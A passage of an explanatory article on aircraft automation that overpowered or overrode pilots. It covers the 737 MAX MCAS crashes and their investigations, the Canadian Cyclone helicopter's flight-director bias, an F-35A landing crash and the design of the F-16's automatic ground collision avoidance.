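Together, the four changes moved the trim from 5.4 units to 0.3 units, almost fully nose-down, in less than 50 seconds (5.4 − 1.9 − 0.1 − 2.1 − 1.0 = 0.3).

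The rates show how much trim he would have needed. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 units per second. The pilots' switches moved it at about 0.2, judging by the captain's eight seconds of trim described above. If MCAS runs for M seconds in total and the pilot trims for P seconds, the change in trim is roughly

ΔS = 0.2P − 0.27M.

To cancel MCAS's trim, the pilot has to trim nose-up for 1.35 seconds for each second that MCAS runs. The captain did so, trimming for eight seconds against six seconds of MCAS. In the four cycles in the table, MCAS ran for about 23 seconds, so the first officer needed 31 seconds of nose-up trim, but he had applied about eight by the time the trim reached 0.3 units. The formula gives a loss of 4.6 units, which is reasonably close to the recorded 5.1 given that the report rounds the times to whole seconds.

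His pull peaked at 103 pounds (47 kg), above the 75-pound certification limit for a brief two-handed pull. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK. MCAS activated for the last time a second before the recording ended.

Investigators later flew the same sequence in Boeing's engineering simulator. When they trimmed in short bursts, the error built up until they could not hold altitude with the column. After two full activations with no trim in response, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

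### Ethiopian 302: the right switches at the wrong trim

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that told pilots to treat this kind of nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches. The FAA made the instruction mandatory the next day. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but their aircraft still crashed.

Ethiopia's accident investigators published the recorder data in a preliminary report in April 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right stayed near 15, and the captain's stick shaker came on. After the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disengaged, MCAS activated.

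| Event | Trim before (units) | Trim after (units) |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS runs for nine seconds | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Pilots trim nose-up briefly | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| MCAS runs again | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Pilots trim nose-up for longer | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Crew use the cutout switches; a third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Two and a half minutes without electric trim | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Two very short electric trim inputs | 2.1 | 2.3 |
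| MCAS runs for about five seconds | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, much sooner than the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did. But the switches only stop the trim where it is. The stabilizer was still trimmed more than 2 units further nose-down than before MCAS activated, so both pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up.

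With the power off, the remaining way to move the stabilizer was the manual wheel beside each pilot's knee. The first officer tried it and told the captain that it was not working. The wheel was probably not broken. It turns the long screw that positions the stabilizer, and two loads were acting on that screw:

- The engines had stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft had accelerated to around 360 knots on the more reliable right-hand display. Air pressure on the tail rises with the square of the speed, so it was about twice what it would have been at 250 knots.
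- The pilots were holding the elevator nose-up to stay out of a dive. The air load from that elevator resisted the stabilizer movement they needed.

Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was not far above high ground. Slowing down would have reduced both loads.

The stabilizer's response to the last two trim inputs implies that the crew had switched the electric trim back on. This could have saved them, because about 12 seconds of continuous trim at 0.2 units per second would have returned the stabilizer to its original position. But they made only two momentary inputs, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again. The aircraft pitched down to around 40 degrees and hit the ground at very high speed.

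Boeing's bulletin included a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column force before moving the cutout switches. In practice this was essential, because a crew that cut the power first might be unable to trim by hand. The Lion Air crew who survived had trimmed repeatedly against MCAS before cutting it out, and could then use the manual trim wheel.

### How Boeing assessed the hazard

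In late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, Boeing assessed the danger of the system activating by mistake. It classed the failure as "major", meaning it could significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload. The two more severe classes are "hazardous", in which the crew may be unable to perform their tasks accurately, and "catastrophic", in which the aircraft cannot continue to a safe landing.

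The class determines how rare a failure must be and how closely the manufacturer must study it. The KNKT gives the limits as one in 100,000 for major failures, one in 10 million for hazardous failures and one in a billion for catastrophic failures. Because the class was only "major", the rules did not require Boeing to trace the component faults that could trigger MCAS, and they allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

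Boeing based the classification on four expectations about pilots, all consistent with FAA guidance:

- They would readily notice an unwanted trim movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the column force.
- They could control the aircraft with the column, without unusual skill or strength.
- They would promptly trim away the force.
- They would carry out any relevant procedure they had memorised.

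The guidance also allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 met that standard in one sense, since he pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first activation. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. The KNKT noted that he was reacting to the force on the column and had no way of knowing that MCAS was causing it. Pulling back was a sensible first response, and on any earlier 737 it would also have stopped the trim.

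In March 2016, flight tests led Boeing to increase the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Boeing reviewed the hazard classification and left it unchanged, reasoning that the high-speed case was more severe and had hardly changed. It did not update the stabilizer safety assessment it submitted to the FAA. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the larger limit, but the agency's flight control specialists may not have known about it. The same month, Boeing began discussing with the FAA a proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that crews were not expected to encounter it, and the FAA accepted the proposal.

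The KNKT report contradicts itself on whether anyone tried the larger 2.5-degree limit in a simulator. Its description of the certification work says that Boeing's pilots evaluated the full low-speed movement and rated it "minor", but its analysis says that the 2.5-degree case was never simulated. The first version seems to come from Boeing's documents, and the report does not explain why the analysis rejects it.

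The tests had two large gaps. Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a failed angle-of-attack sensor, so the pilots in the simulator did not face the stick shaker and conflicting displays that accompanied MCAS in both accidents. The tests also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed that case and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilot would trim fully back each time. MCAS could drive the stabilizer to its limit only if the pilot did not fully trim back, and the assumption ruled that out.

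The sensor was not reliable enough to make up for this. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations during or soon after take-off, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737, or about one per 10 million hours. The KNKT made a rougher estimate for the MAX of one failure per million hours, based on a single event. Boeing's longer record is better evidence, and it would put the sensor near the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure. The maximum for a failure that can destroy the aircraft is about 100 times lower.

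The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the assumptions before either foreign inquiry had finished, and made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly, without clearly explaining how to account for the effect of several alerts at once. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

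The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft. It also asked for better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help a crew find the fault behind a group of alerts.

### Design, crew and maintenance

The KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them by importance. Five concern the design and what Boeing told pilots about it: assumptions about how pilots would respond, the incomplete review that resulted from those assumptions, reliance on one sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, and the missing alert. Three concern maintenance and record-keeping, and the last concerns how the crew and air traffic control handled the emergency.

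The KNKT also found problems with how the pilots responded. The first officer could not recall the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and was slow to find the checklist. His training records showed earlier trouble with aircraft handling and with identifying the right checklist. The captain did not assign tasks, and neither pilot declared an emergency, though doing so might have stopped the heading changes.

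*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, mainly blamed Boeing's failures in designing the aircraft and the FAA's failures in overseeing it. Both had suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations themselves were at fault.

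The dispute was sharper over Ethiopian 302. Ethiopia's final report, released in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by a faulty sensor. The NTSB and the French BEA, which had taken part in the investigation, agreed about MCAS but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. The BEA pointed to the crew's failure to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, their use of high thrust and their limited use of electric trim. The NTSB also disputed the Ethiopian explanation for the sensor failure and thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

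The criticisms of the Ethiopian crew fairly identify what could have saved the aircraft, since less thrust or more trim would have made a large difference. But they explain the two accidents less persuasively. Three crews faced this failure, and none consistently trimmed away the force as Boeing had assumed. The surviving crew needed more than three minutes and had extra people in the cockpit.

Design deserves the most weight in explaining the two crashes, because in both the automatic trim function could act repeatedly on one false sensor reading while the pilots pulled against it. Maintenance cannot account for both crashes, since the Lion Air sensor was miscalibrated before installation but the Ethiopian sensor failed suddenly after take-off. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash, and different crew actions might have prevented either one.

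### The tanker with the same function

Boeing already had a version of MCAS with stronger protections. The US Air Force's KC-46, a refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767, uses that version because the aircraft's weight and balance shift as it moves and offloads fuel.

After the Ethiopian crash, the Air Force reviewed its training. A spokeswoman said in March 2019 that the KC-46 tanker compares readings from two sensors and that the pilots' manual inputs override MCAS. On the MAX, a single sensor could activate MCAS, and pulling back on the control column did not interrupt it.

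| | Original 737 MAX | KC-46 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | Two, compared |
| Pilot's manual input | Trim switches interrupt MCAS, but it can return after five seconds; the column does not interrupt it | Has priority over MCAS |

The comparison is limited because the tanker has a different airframe and a different reason for needing MCAS, and the Air Force did not specify in its short statement which inputs take priority or for how long. But the comparison does show that Boeing could build MCAS with a second sensor and a stronger rule in the pilot's favour, neither of which the MAX's hazard classification had required.

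### The redesigned MCAS

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. Boeing's new software made three changes to MCAS, which the KNKT described while the work was still under way:

- The computers compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS does not activate.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling the column.

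The first change would have prevented every false activation in the two accidents, since the sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by about 60 on the Ethiopian one. The other two matter if both sensors are wrong together, or if some other fault triggers MCAS. The second keeps repeated activations from adding up. The third limits how far the trim can go, so a pilot can keep the aircraft level just by pulling on the column, which gives the pilot much of what column cutout had provided.

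The drawback is that the aircraft flies without MCAS when the sensors disagree. This is a reasonable trade-off because MCAS was meant to adjust the feel of the column in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, while its false activation could overpower them in ordinary flight.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020 but required airlines to install the new software and a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, separate some of the trim wiring, and test the sensors on each aircraft. The two flight control computers now check each other's trim commands. Pilots had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid. Under the revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, crews control the pitch with both the column and electric trim before using the cutout switches. According to the procedure, slowing down makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn, and both pilots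 may need to turn it together.

### Changes to certification

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which has two provisions directly relevant to MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without direct pilot input. The FAA must also review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour underlying a critical design feature before it lets a manufacturer's own staff approve that feature. Before the act, Boeing employees acting for the FAA could approve much of the MAX's design.

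In December 2022, Congress passed another law, which let Boeing certify two more versions of the MAX without a modern crew-alerting system. As a condition, it required an additional calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing must also offer both for older MAX aircraft, and airlines must install them within three years of the certification of the largest version, the MAX 10. The stick shaker, a stall warning, had run for most of both accident flights, and the KNKT thought its noise might have masked the sound of the moving trim wheel.

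The FAA then revised its system safety rules, effective September 2024. The new rules standardise how manufacturers assess failures across an aircraft's systems and set stricter limits on hidden faults that become dangerous only when something else fails.

Of these changes, the review of human assumptions most directly addresses the error in the MAX's assessment. The 2024 rule still sets stricter requirements for more severe failures, and severity often depends on how pilots are expected to respond. If a manufacturer again assumed that pilots would counter every unwanted trim input, it could again underestimate the severity of the failure unless the FAA challenged the assumption or tested it with representative crews.

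## The Canadian Cyclone helicopter: an override that was never tested

On 29 April 2020, a Canadian CH-148 Cyclone helicopter, call sign Stalker 22, crashed into the Ionian Sea behind the frigate it was returning to, killing all six people on board. As in the 737 MAX accidents, the automation was commanding nose-down while the pilot pulled back. But the opposing command had built up inside the fly-by-wire software, where neither pilot could see it, rather than coming from a motor moving a tail surface.

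Two military inquiries examined the accident. A board of inquiry finished its report in November 2020, and the air force's flight safety investigators released theirs in June 2021. They agreed on how the helicopter came to dive, but differed over how well the crew had worked together and whether the automation should disconnect itself.

### The turn back to the ship

A helicopter pilot controls pitch and roll with a stick called the cyclic, which tilts the main rotor. Pulling it back raises the nose. Pedals change the thrust of the tail rotor to swing the nose left or right. The Cyclone, which Sikorsky developed from its S-92 civil helicopter, is fly-by-wire. Its flight director can also fly the helicopter through the flight control computers, so news reports on the accident usually call the flight director the autopilot.

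Stalker 22, carrying four crew and two passengers, was returning to HMCS Fredericton from a surveillance mission to practise flight deck operations. According to the Government of Canada's official summary, *CH148822 Cyclone* (2021), the helicopter flew past the ship's port side from stern to bow, turned left to fly back past it, and then began a final left turn behind the ship to set up the approach.

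Crews called this kind of tight reversal a "return to target". Global News' *Canadian Forces pilots not warned about autopilot before deadly Cyclone crash* reports the board's findings that the pilot raised the nose and used the pedals to bring the tail around, in a manoeuvre that lasted less than 20 seconds. The flight director was still engaged, with its airspeed set to about 260 km/h (140 knots). Wings Magazine reported that it was also set to hold an altitude. The pilot's inputs were therefore very different from what the flight director was set to do.

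As the helicopter came around, its nose dropped. The pilot pulled the cyclic all the way back, but the helicopter kept descending and hit the water within seconds.

### How the bias built up

A Cyclone pilot could override the flight director without switching it off. This worked well for brief corrections. In a longer manoeuvre, the software in effect added up the difference between the pilot's inputs and the flight director's commands, which the investigators named the Command Model Attitude Bias Phenomenon.

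A command model is the part of some fly-by-wire control laws that works out how the aircraft ought to move in response to the pilot's input. The rest of the software then adjusts the controls until the aircraft matches the model. If the model's target attitude is wrong, the aircraft will follow the wrong target accurately. Combining the two inquiries' findings gives this sequence:

1. The crew engaged a flight director mode that held airspeed by adjusting pitch.
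2. The pilot overrode it with the cyclic and pedals, but the mode stayed engaged.
3. The computers went on processing the pilot's inputs together with the mode's target. The more the pilot commanded by hand, the more bias accumulated.
4. Because he was manoeuvring in several axes at once, with large pedal inputs, the bias took the form of a nose-down error in pitch.
5. When he pulled back to recover, the bias cancelled so much of his command that even full aft cyclic could not raise the nose enough.
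6. He could have regained enough control only by deselecting the flight director mode.

A nose-down bias fits the mode. A helicopter speeds up by lowering its nose, which tilts the rotor's thrust forward. Raising the nose in a tight turn reduces speed, so a system correcting back to 140 knots would command the nose down.

A simplified example shows why the length of the override matters. The numbers are invented, and the real control law is more complicated. Suppose full aft cyclic can command 25 degrees of nose-up attitude, and the pilot's attitude differs from the mode's target by a steady 20 degrees. If the bias grows each second by a tenth of that difference, it grows by 2 degrees per second, and the nose-up command left to the pilot after t seconds is

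N(t) = 25 − 2t.

| Length of override (s) | Nose-down bias (degrees) | Result of full aft cyclic (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 21 up |
| 5 | 10 | 15 up |
| 10 | 20 | 5 up |
| 15 | 30 | 5 down |

A test pilot who overrode this system for two seconds would find slightly weaker control and might not notice anything wrong. After 12.5 seconds, the pilot would have no nose-up command left. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fix to software problem behind naval helicopter crash needed ‘forthwith’* (2021) reports that the board of inquiry similarly said the bias could greatly reduce, or even exceed, the pilot's ability to control the aircraft.

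The effect resembles the opposing trim at Nagoya, but that aircraft stayed out of trim after the autopilot disconnected. On the Cyclone, the investigators' findings imply that deselecting the mode would have been enough to restore control. The pilot could do this with a single button on the cyclic, but he had to know he needed to and press it while the helicopter was still high enough to recover.

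### What the crew could have noticed

The crew had some indication that the flight director was engaged, but none that a bias was building up. National Defence's *Flight Safety Investigation Report for Stalker 22 Accident* (2021) says the mode display might not have drawn enough of the pilot's attention during the manoeuvre. The pilot was also flying a tight turn close to the sea and looking for a ship, which left little time to study the display.

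The flying pilot's clearest cue was probably that the helicopter did not pitch up as it should have when he pulled back, but that cue came late. A nose-low attitude is normal in the second half of a reversal like this one, so a dropping nose would not have looked alarming at first. By the time it was clear that full aft cyclic was not raising the nose, the helicopter was descending fast at low altitude. The board found no evidence that he realised he had lost control until it was too late, and thought he was unaware that the computer would try to regain control near the end of the turn.

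The crew knew how to avoid the conflict. They had decoupled the flight director for their first return-to-target turn, so that it no longer drove the controls. iNFOnews' *Autopilot issue contributed to naval helicopter crash that killed six* (2021) reports that investigators could not determine why they did not do so for the second. The crew may have forgotten or thought it made little difference. Pilots regularly overrode the flight director without pressing the button, and nothing in their experience or training had shown them that a long override could take away their control.

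### Why testing missed the problem

The flight control system met its specifications, and the investigators found that Sikorsky, the airworthiness authorities and the air force had all been unaware of the bias before the accident. The certification tests did not examine what would happen if a pilot overrode the flight director for more than a moment in a complex manoeuvre. *Software issue contributed to naval helicopter crash that killed six* (Reynolds, 2021) quotes the board as saying that the designers had never intended the system to be overridden for long periods, "and therefore this was never tested".

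That reasoning assumes that pilots will do only what the designers intended, but nothing in the Cyclone enforced this. The flight director did not disconnect after a long override or warn the crew about one, and the manuals did not explicitly tell pilots to switch it off before manoeuvring by hand. The board said pilots were known to override it occasionally, while the flight safety investigators called this common practice. Even by the board's milder description, long overrides were foreseeable. Boeing had made a similar error in its assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

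Within seven weeks of the crash, investigators had used flight recorder data to replicate the accident conditions in a Cyclone simulator and had ruled out a mechanical failure, according to National Defence's *Operational pause of CH-148 Cyclone fleet lifted* (2020). This suggests that testers could have found the bias safely in the simulator years earlier if they had flown a long override with the right mode engaged and large pedal inputs. The combination was specific, though, and a test team that did not suspect a problem might easily have tried long overrides in one axis at a time and found nothing.

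Earlier, in 2017, a Cyclone had suddenly dropped several hundred feet during a test flight. Reynolds reports that the drop was blamed on defective software. The air force then prohibited certain manoeuvres. News reports do not connect that fault with the bias, but it was a reason to examine more closely how the control laws behaved in unusual manoeuvres.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, thought certification should have caught the problem because it was foreseeable. After Nagoya and Sumburgh, the general danger certainly was foreseeable. The specific way the pedals and the airspeed mode were involved would have been much harder to predict, which is a reason to test long overrides broadly.

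### Crew coordination, manuals and the manoeuvre

The flight safety investigators did not attribute the accident to the software alone. Brigadier-General John Alexander, the air force's director of flight safety, said that it resulted from several factors and "could have happened to any other crew on any other day". Besides the bias and the weak mode display, the investigators identified these causes:

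- The flying pilot did not tell the rest of the crew that he was overriding the flight director, and nobody challenged him.
- Flight manuals contained confusing or misleading information, and their sections on automation were incomplete.
- The document that defines how Canada intends to use the Cyclone, its Statement of Operating Intent, did not include the return-to-target manoeuvre.
- Nobody had written a standard procedure for flying it.
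- Pilots commonly overrode the flight director while it was engaged.

They described the crew's coordination as ineffective and said that other parts of the mission had also lacked standardised coordination. The board of inquiry was more favourable, concluding that the pilots were not distracted, that they "flew well together", and that the co-pilot had good awareness of the situation.

The two assessments are closer than they seem, because a crew can work together smoothly and still leave out a callout that could have helped. The board recommended creating signals for pilots to warn each other about long overrides, which suggests that crews had no established way to do this. The lack of a callout therefore seems to reflect how the fleet operated more than how these two pilots performed. A callout would have helped only if the other pilot knew that a long override was dangerous.

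The manoeuvre became the central issue in court. The families of the six who died sued Sikorsky in a US federal court in Pennsylvania in July 2023, alleging that the company had been grossly negligent in designing the helicopter and had not tested the system thoroughly. Sikorsky replied that the pilots should not have flown a return to target because it was not in the flight manual, according to Niles, in *Sikorsky Settles Suit Over Military Helicopter Crash*. The parties reached a confidential settlement, which Curley (2025) reported on 1 July 2025 in *Sikorsky Inks Settlement In Canadian Military Chopper Deaths*. There was therefore no public ruling on who was to blame.

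The official findings partly support Sikorsky's argument, since the air force had neither documented the manoeuvre nor listed it as a requirement. But other Cyclone crews flew it too, and a maritime helicopter sometimes has to turn back quickly towards something in the water, such as a person overboard. A manual that omits a manoeuvre also gives pilots less warning than one that prohibits it and explains why. The air force has prohibited the return-to-target manoeuvre since the crash, and the investigators asked for a working group to decide whether crews need it.

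### Automatic disconnect or a change to the control law

Both inquiries wanted better training and clearer information about the automation, but they proposed different changes to the aircraft.

The board of inquiry asked the military to consider an automatic disconnect that would switch the flight director off if a pilot overrode it in several axes or for too long. This would address the pilot's most likely mistake, leaving the flight director on without realising that it matters.

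The flight safety investigators did not adopt this proposal. They warned that an automatic disconnect could be dangerous when a pilot was relying on the flight director. A pilot hovering over dark water, for example, might be correcting one axis by hand while expecting the automation to hold the altitude. They wanted Sikorsky to address the accumulation of bias in the software and make the displays show more clearly which modes were engaged. Until then, pilots were to train to press the disconnect button almost immediately if the helicopter did not respond as they wanted.

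Their objection to an automatic disconnect is reasonable, and removing the bias would correct the fault without taking away help that a pilot might need. But it is the harder change to make. A military source told the Canadian Press that altering the control law could have a "butterfly effect" and cause problems elsewhere. Training is the weakest of these protections on its own. A pilot relying on it would have to diagnose a conflict within seconds, near the water, which the crews at Nagoya and Sumburgh failed to do with more time. A pilot who has practised pressing one button whenever the response seems wrong does not need a full diagnosis, but still has to notice that something is wrong.

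### Whether the repair has reached the fleet

The Cyclones returned to flying in June 2020, long before any agreement on new software. National Defence relied on briefing crews about the conditions that led to the crash and how to avoid or escape them. The fleet flew more than 4,000 hours in the following year. In July 2021 the department said Sikorsky and the air force had thoroughly explored how similar problems might arise and had concluded that the helicopter was safe. It called the software change a very high priority and said work was under way to make pilots more aware of the flight director's state.

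By June 2022 the department and Sikorsky had agreed on a technical solution, according to CTV News' *Software fix following naval helicopter crash not complete one year after report* (2022). It had three parts:

- Pilots would have more freedom to manoeuvre safely while overriding the flight director.
- The flight director would disconnect automatically if an unsafe condition arose.
- The warnings would use different colours and wording, with flashing lights.

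So the plan included the automatic disconnect that the flight safety investigators had been wary of. Greg Jamieson, an industrial engineer at the University of Toronto, objected that the description did not directly address the accumulated bias. He also pointed out that the plan added another piece of automation, which would have to determine when the pilot's commands should take priority. He called setting those limits "a very challenging problem".

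His criticism is fair, judging by the public description. A disconnect that acts only once a condition is unsafe may act too late for a helicopter close to the sea. The promise of more freedom to manoeuvre could mean that Sikorsky would reduce or limit the bias. That would answer much of his objection, but the department did not explain how this part would work.

Nearly three years after the accident, the parties were still discussing an implementation plan and had not announced a cost or schedule, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Ottawa still investigating software problem that led to military helicopter crash*. Canada had agreed to pay because the work fell outside its existing contract with Sikorsky. When the families sued in July 2023, their lawyers said the company had still not fixed the software, Global News reported.

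Since then, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that the new control software is in service. The Government of Canada's *CH-148 Cyclone procurement project*, a page updated in August 2025, states that all Cyclones deployed on ships had reached their final planned configuration by summer 2024, but it does not mention the repair. Reaching that configuration is not evidence of the repair either, because the configuration's last qualification flight took place in September 2020, before the investigators had finished their report. The air force may have installed some of the display changes, or all of the software, without announcing it.

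The Cyclones are still in use. In October 2026 one damaged its tail with its rotor blades while landing on a frigate in the Norwegian Sea. No one was injured. The Royal Canadian Air Force's *CH148813 Cyclone* (2026) reports no technical fault so far, and nothing in it suggests a link to the bias. The fleet will not be fully operational until at least 2029, which Pugliese's *Cyclone helicopters won't be fully operational until 2029* (2026) attributes to shortages of spare parts and other supply problems.

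### The F-35A at Eglin

On 19 May 2020, three weeks after the loss of Stalker 22, a US Air Force F-35A fighter crashed while landing at night at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The crash involved a conflict between the pilot and a control law. The pilot ejected and survived.

The Air Force's accident investigation board found two causes. The aircraft touched down at 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast, and its tail surfaces then conflicted with the pilot's commands. He had left a speed-hold function on, so the aircraft arrived fast and with its nose too low. It bounced, and his stick inputs fell out of sync with its pitching. He applied full power and pulled back to take off again, but the control law kept the tail surfaces in a nose-down position. When the aircraft still hadn't responded as he wanted after a few seconds, he ejected.

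The F-35A has no mechanical link that would have let the pilot overrule the software. Unlike the Cyclone's crew, he also had no flight director mode he could deselect to regain control of the tail. The speed hold explains the fast landing, but the conflict was between his stick inputs and the basic control law. The board also listed fatigue, a misaligned helmet display and the pilot's limited knowledge of the flight control logic as contributing factors.

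The simulator was less useful here than in the Cyclone investigation. Pilots who flew the same fast landing in an F-35 simulator recovered, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce how the aircraft's control law behaved after the bounce. Practising in it could therefore have taught a pilot to expect the aircraft to respond in a way that it would not.

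## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance: taking control from the pilot by design

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. Its designers intended it to take precedence over the pilot for a few seconds, whereas at Nagoya and in the Ionian Sea the automation overpowered the pilots through side effects that its designers had not dealt with. The designers of Auto GCAS had to decide when it should take over and what the pilot could still do while it had control.

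The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Between 1992 and 2004, 34 such crashes in Air Force F-16s killed 24 people (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*).

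Warnings had not solved the problem of pilots flying into the ground. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that a warning must sound early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot does not need it. Some pilots learned to ignore these warnings, and others missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots were no less likely to fly into the ground.

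On 5 May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021). His instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. At 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS began to roll the aircraft upright and pull up. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student says he woke to the instructor's voice, saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. An Aviation Week account, reposted in the forum thread *Auto-GCAS at work*, states that his pull raised the load from the system's standard 5 g to 9.1 g and that the aircraft cleared the ground by about 2,940 feet. His pull probably accounts for much of that margin, because the system times its 5 g recovery to clear the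 ground narrowly.

### How the recovery works

The system repeats the first three of these steps continuously:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb, and it allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
2. It locates the aircraft on a stored map of ground heights and scans the area ahead. The scan is usually fan-shaped. It bends into a turn, and in a steep dive it covers every direction in which the aircraft might pull out. The highest point in each strip of ground goes into a simple side-on profile.
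3. It compares the predicted recovery with that profile, plus a safety buffer.
4. As the margin shrinks, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other.
5. When the predicted recovery touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls.
6. Once the aircraft will clear the terrain, the system ends the recovery and notifies the pilot.

If z(s) is the height of the predicted recovery at distance s ahead, T(s) is the height of the terrain and b is the buffer, the recovery starts when

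min [z(s) − T(s) − b] ≤ 0,

where the minimum covers the whole recovery path. The test uses the recovery path, not the path the aircraft is on. An F-16 diving at a ground target is always on a collision course, but the system does nothing as long as a recovery started at that moment would still clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a controller that engineers cannot fully verify, in this case the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. However, researchers see similar monitors as a way to supervise AI pilots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers related safety filters on a research F-16.

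### Three priorities, in order

Griffin and colleagues give three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might cause harm or obstruct the mission, the system becomes inactive. The detailed requirements apply this rule to particular situations:

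| Situation | Why a recovery could be wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting system, such as navigation, has failed | It could steer the aircraft into the ground | No automatic recovery |
| Speed is too low or angle of attack too high | The pilot could lose control of the aircraft | No automatic recovery |
| Aerial refuelling | It would be an abrupt manoeuvre close to a tanker | No automatic recovery |
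| Landing | Every approach is a descent towards the ground | Standby once the landing gear is down |
| Very low flying on purpose | Normal buffers would cause unwanted recoveries | The pilot can select smaller buffers or switch the system off |

The first row shows the clearest difference from the original MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. Auto GCAS also depends on some equipment that has no backup, so its designers put integrity monitors inside the redundant flight control computer to check that equipment before allowing a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues note that without such checks, a navigation failure could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

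Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with avoiding collisions last, was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can switch the system off, and then it prevents no crashes. Suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but a third of pilots find it annoying and switch it off. Another design prevents 90%, and every pilot leaves it on. If the pilots who switch off the first design face the same risk as those who leave it on, it prevents about 65% of crashes overall, fewer than the second design.

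The order also has a drawback. Several air forces asked for protection during landing, where most past gear-down accidents involved a failure to hold the proper descent path. Griffin and colleagues report that a study found automatic recovery would be difficult to add for this phase and likely to interrupt normal landings. They proposed an automatic landing system instead.

### Measuring what counts as too early

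Engineers call an unneeded intervention a nuisance, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also applies the word to badly timed or disruptive ones. To make nuisances measurable, the F-16 team asked when a pilot who could see the danger would pull up.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached their limit of comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety ratings helped the researchers identify runs in which a pilot had reacted earlier or later than intended.

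The researchers measured the start of each recovery by the time available, which is zero when the recovery would only just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds as the threshold for a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time less than that remained. The designers therefore had a window of 1.5 seconds between too early and too late, and every error in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery had to fit inside it.

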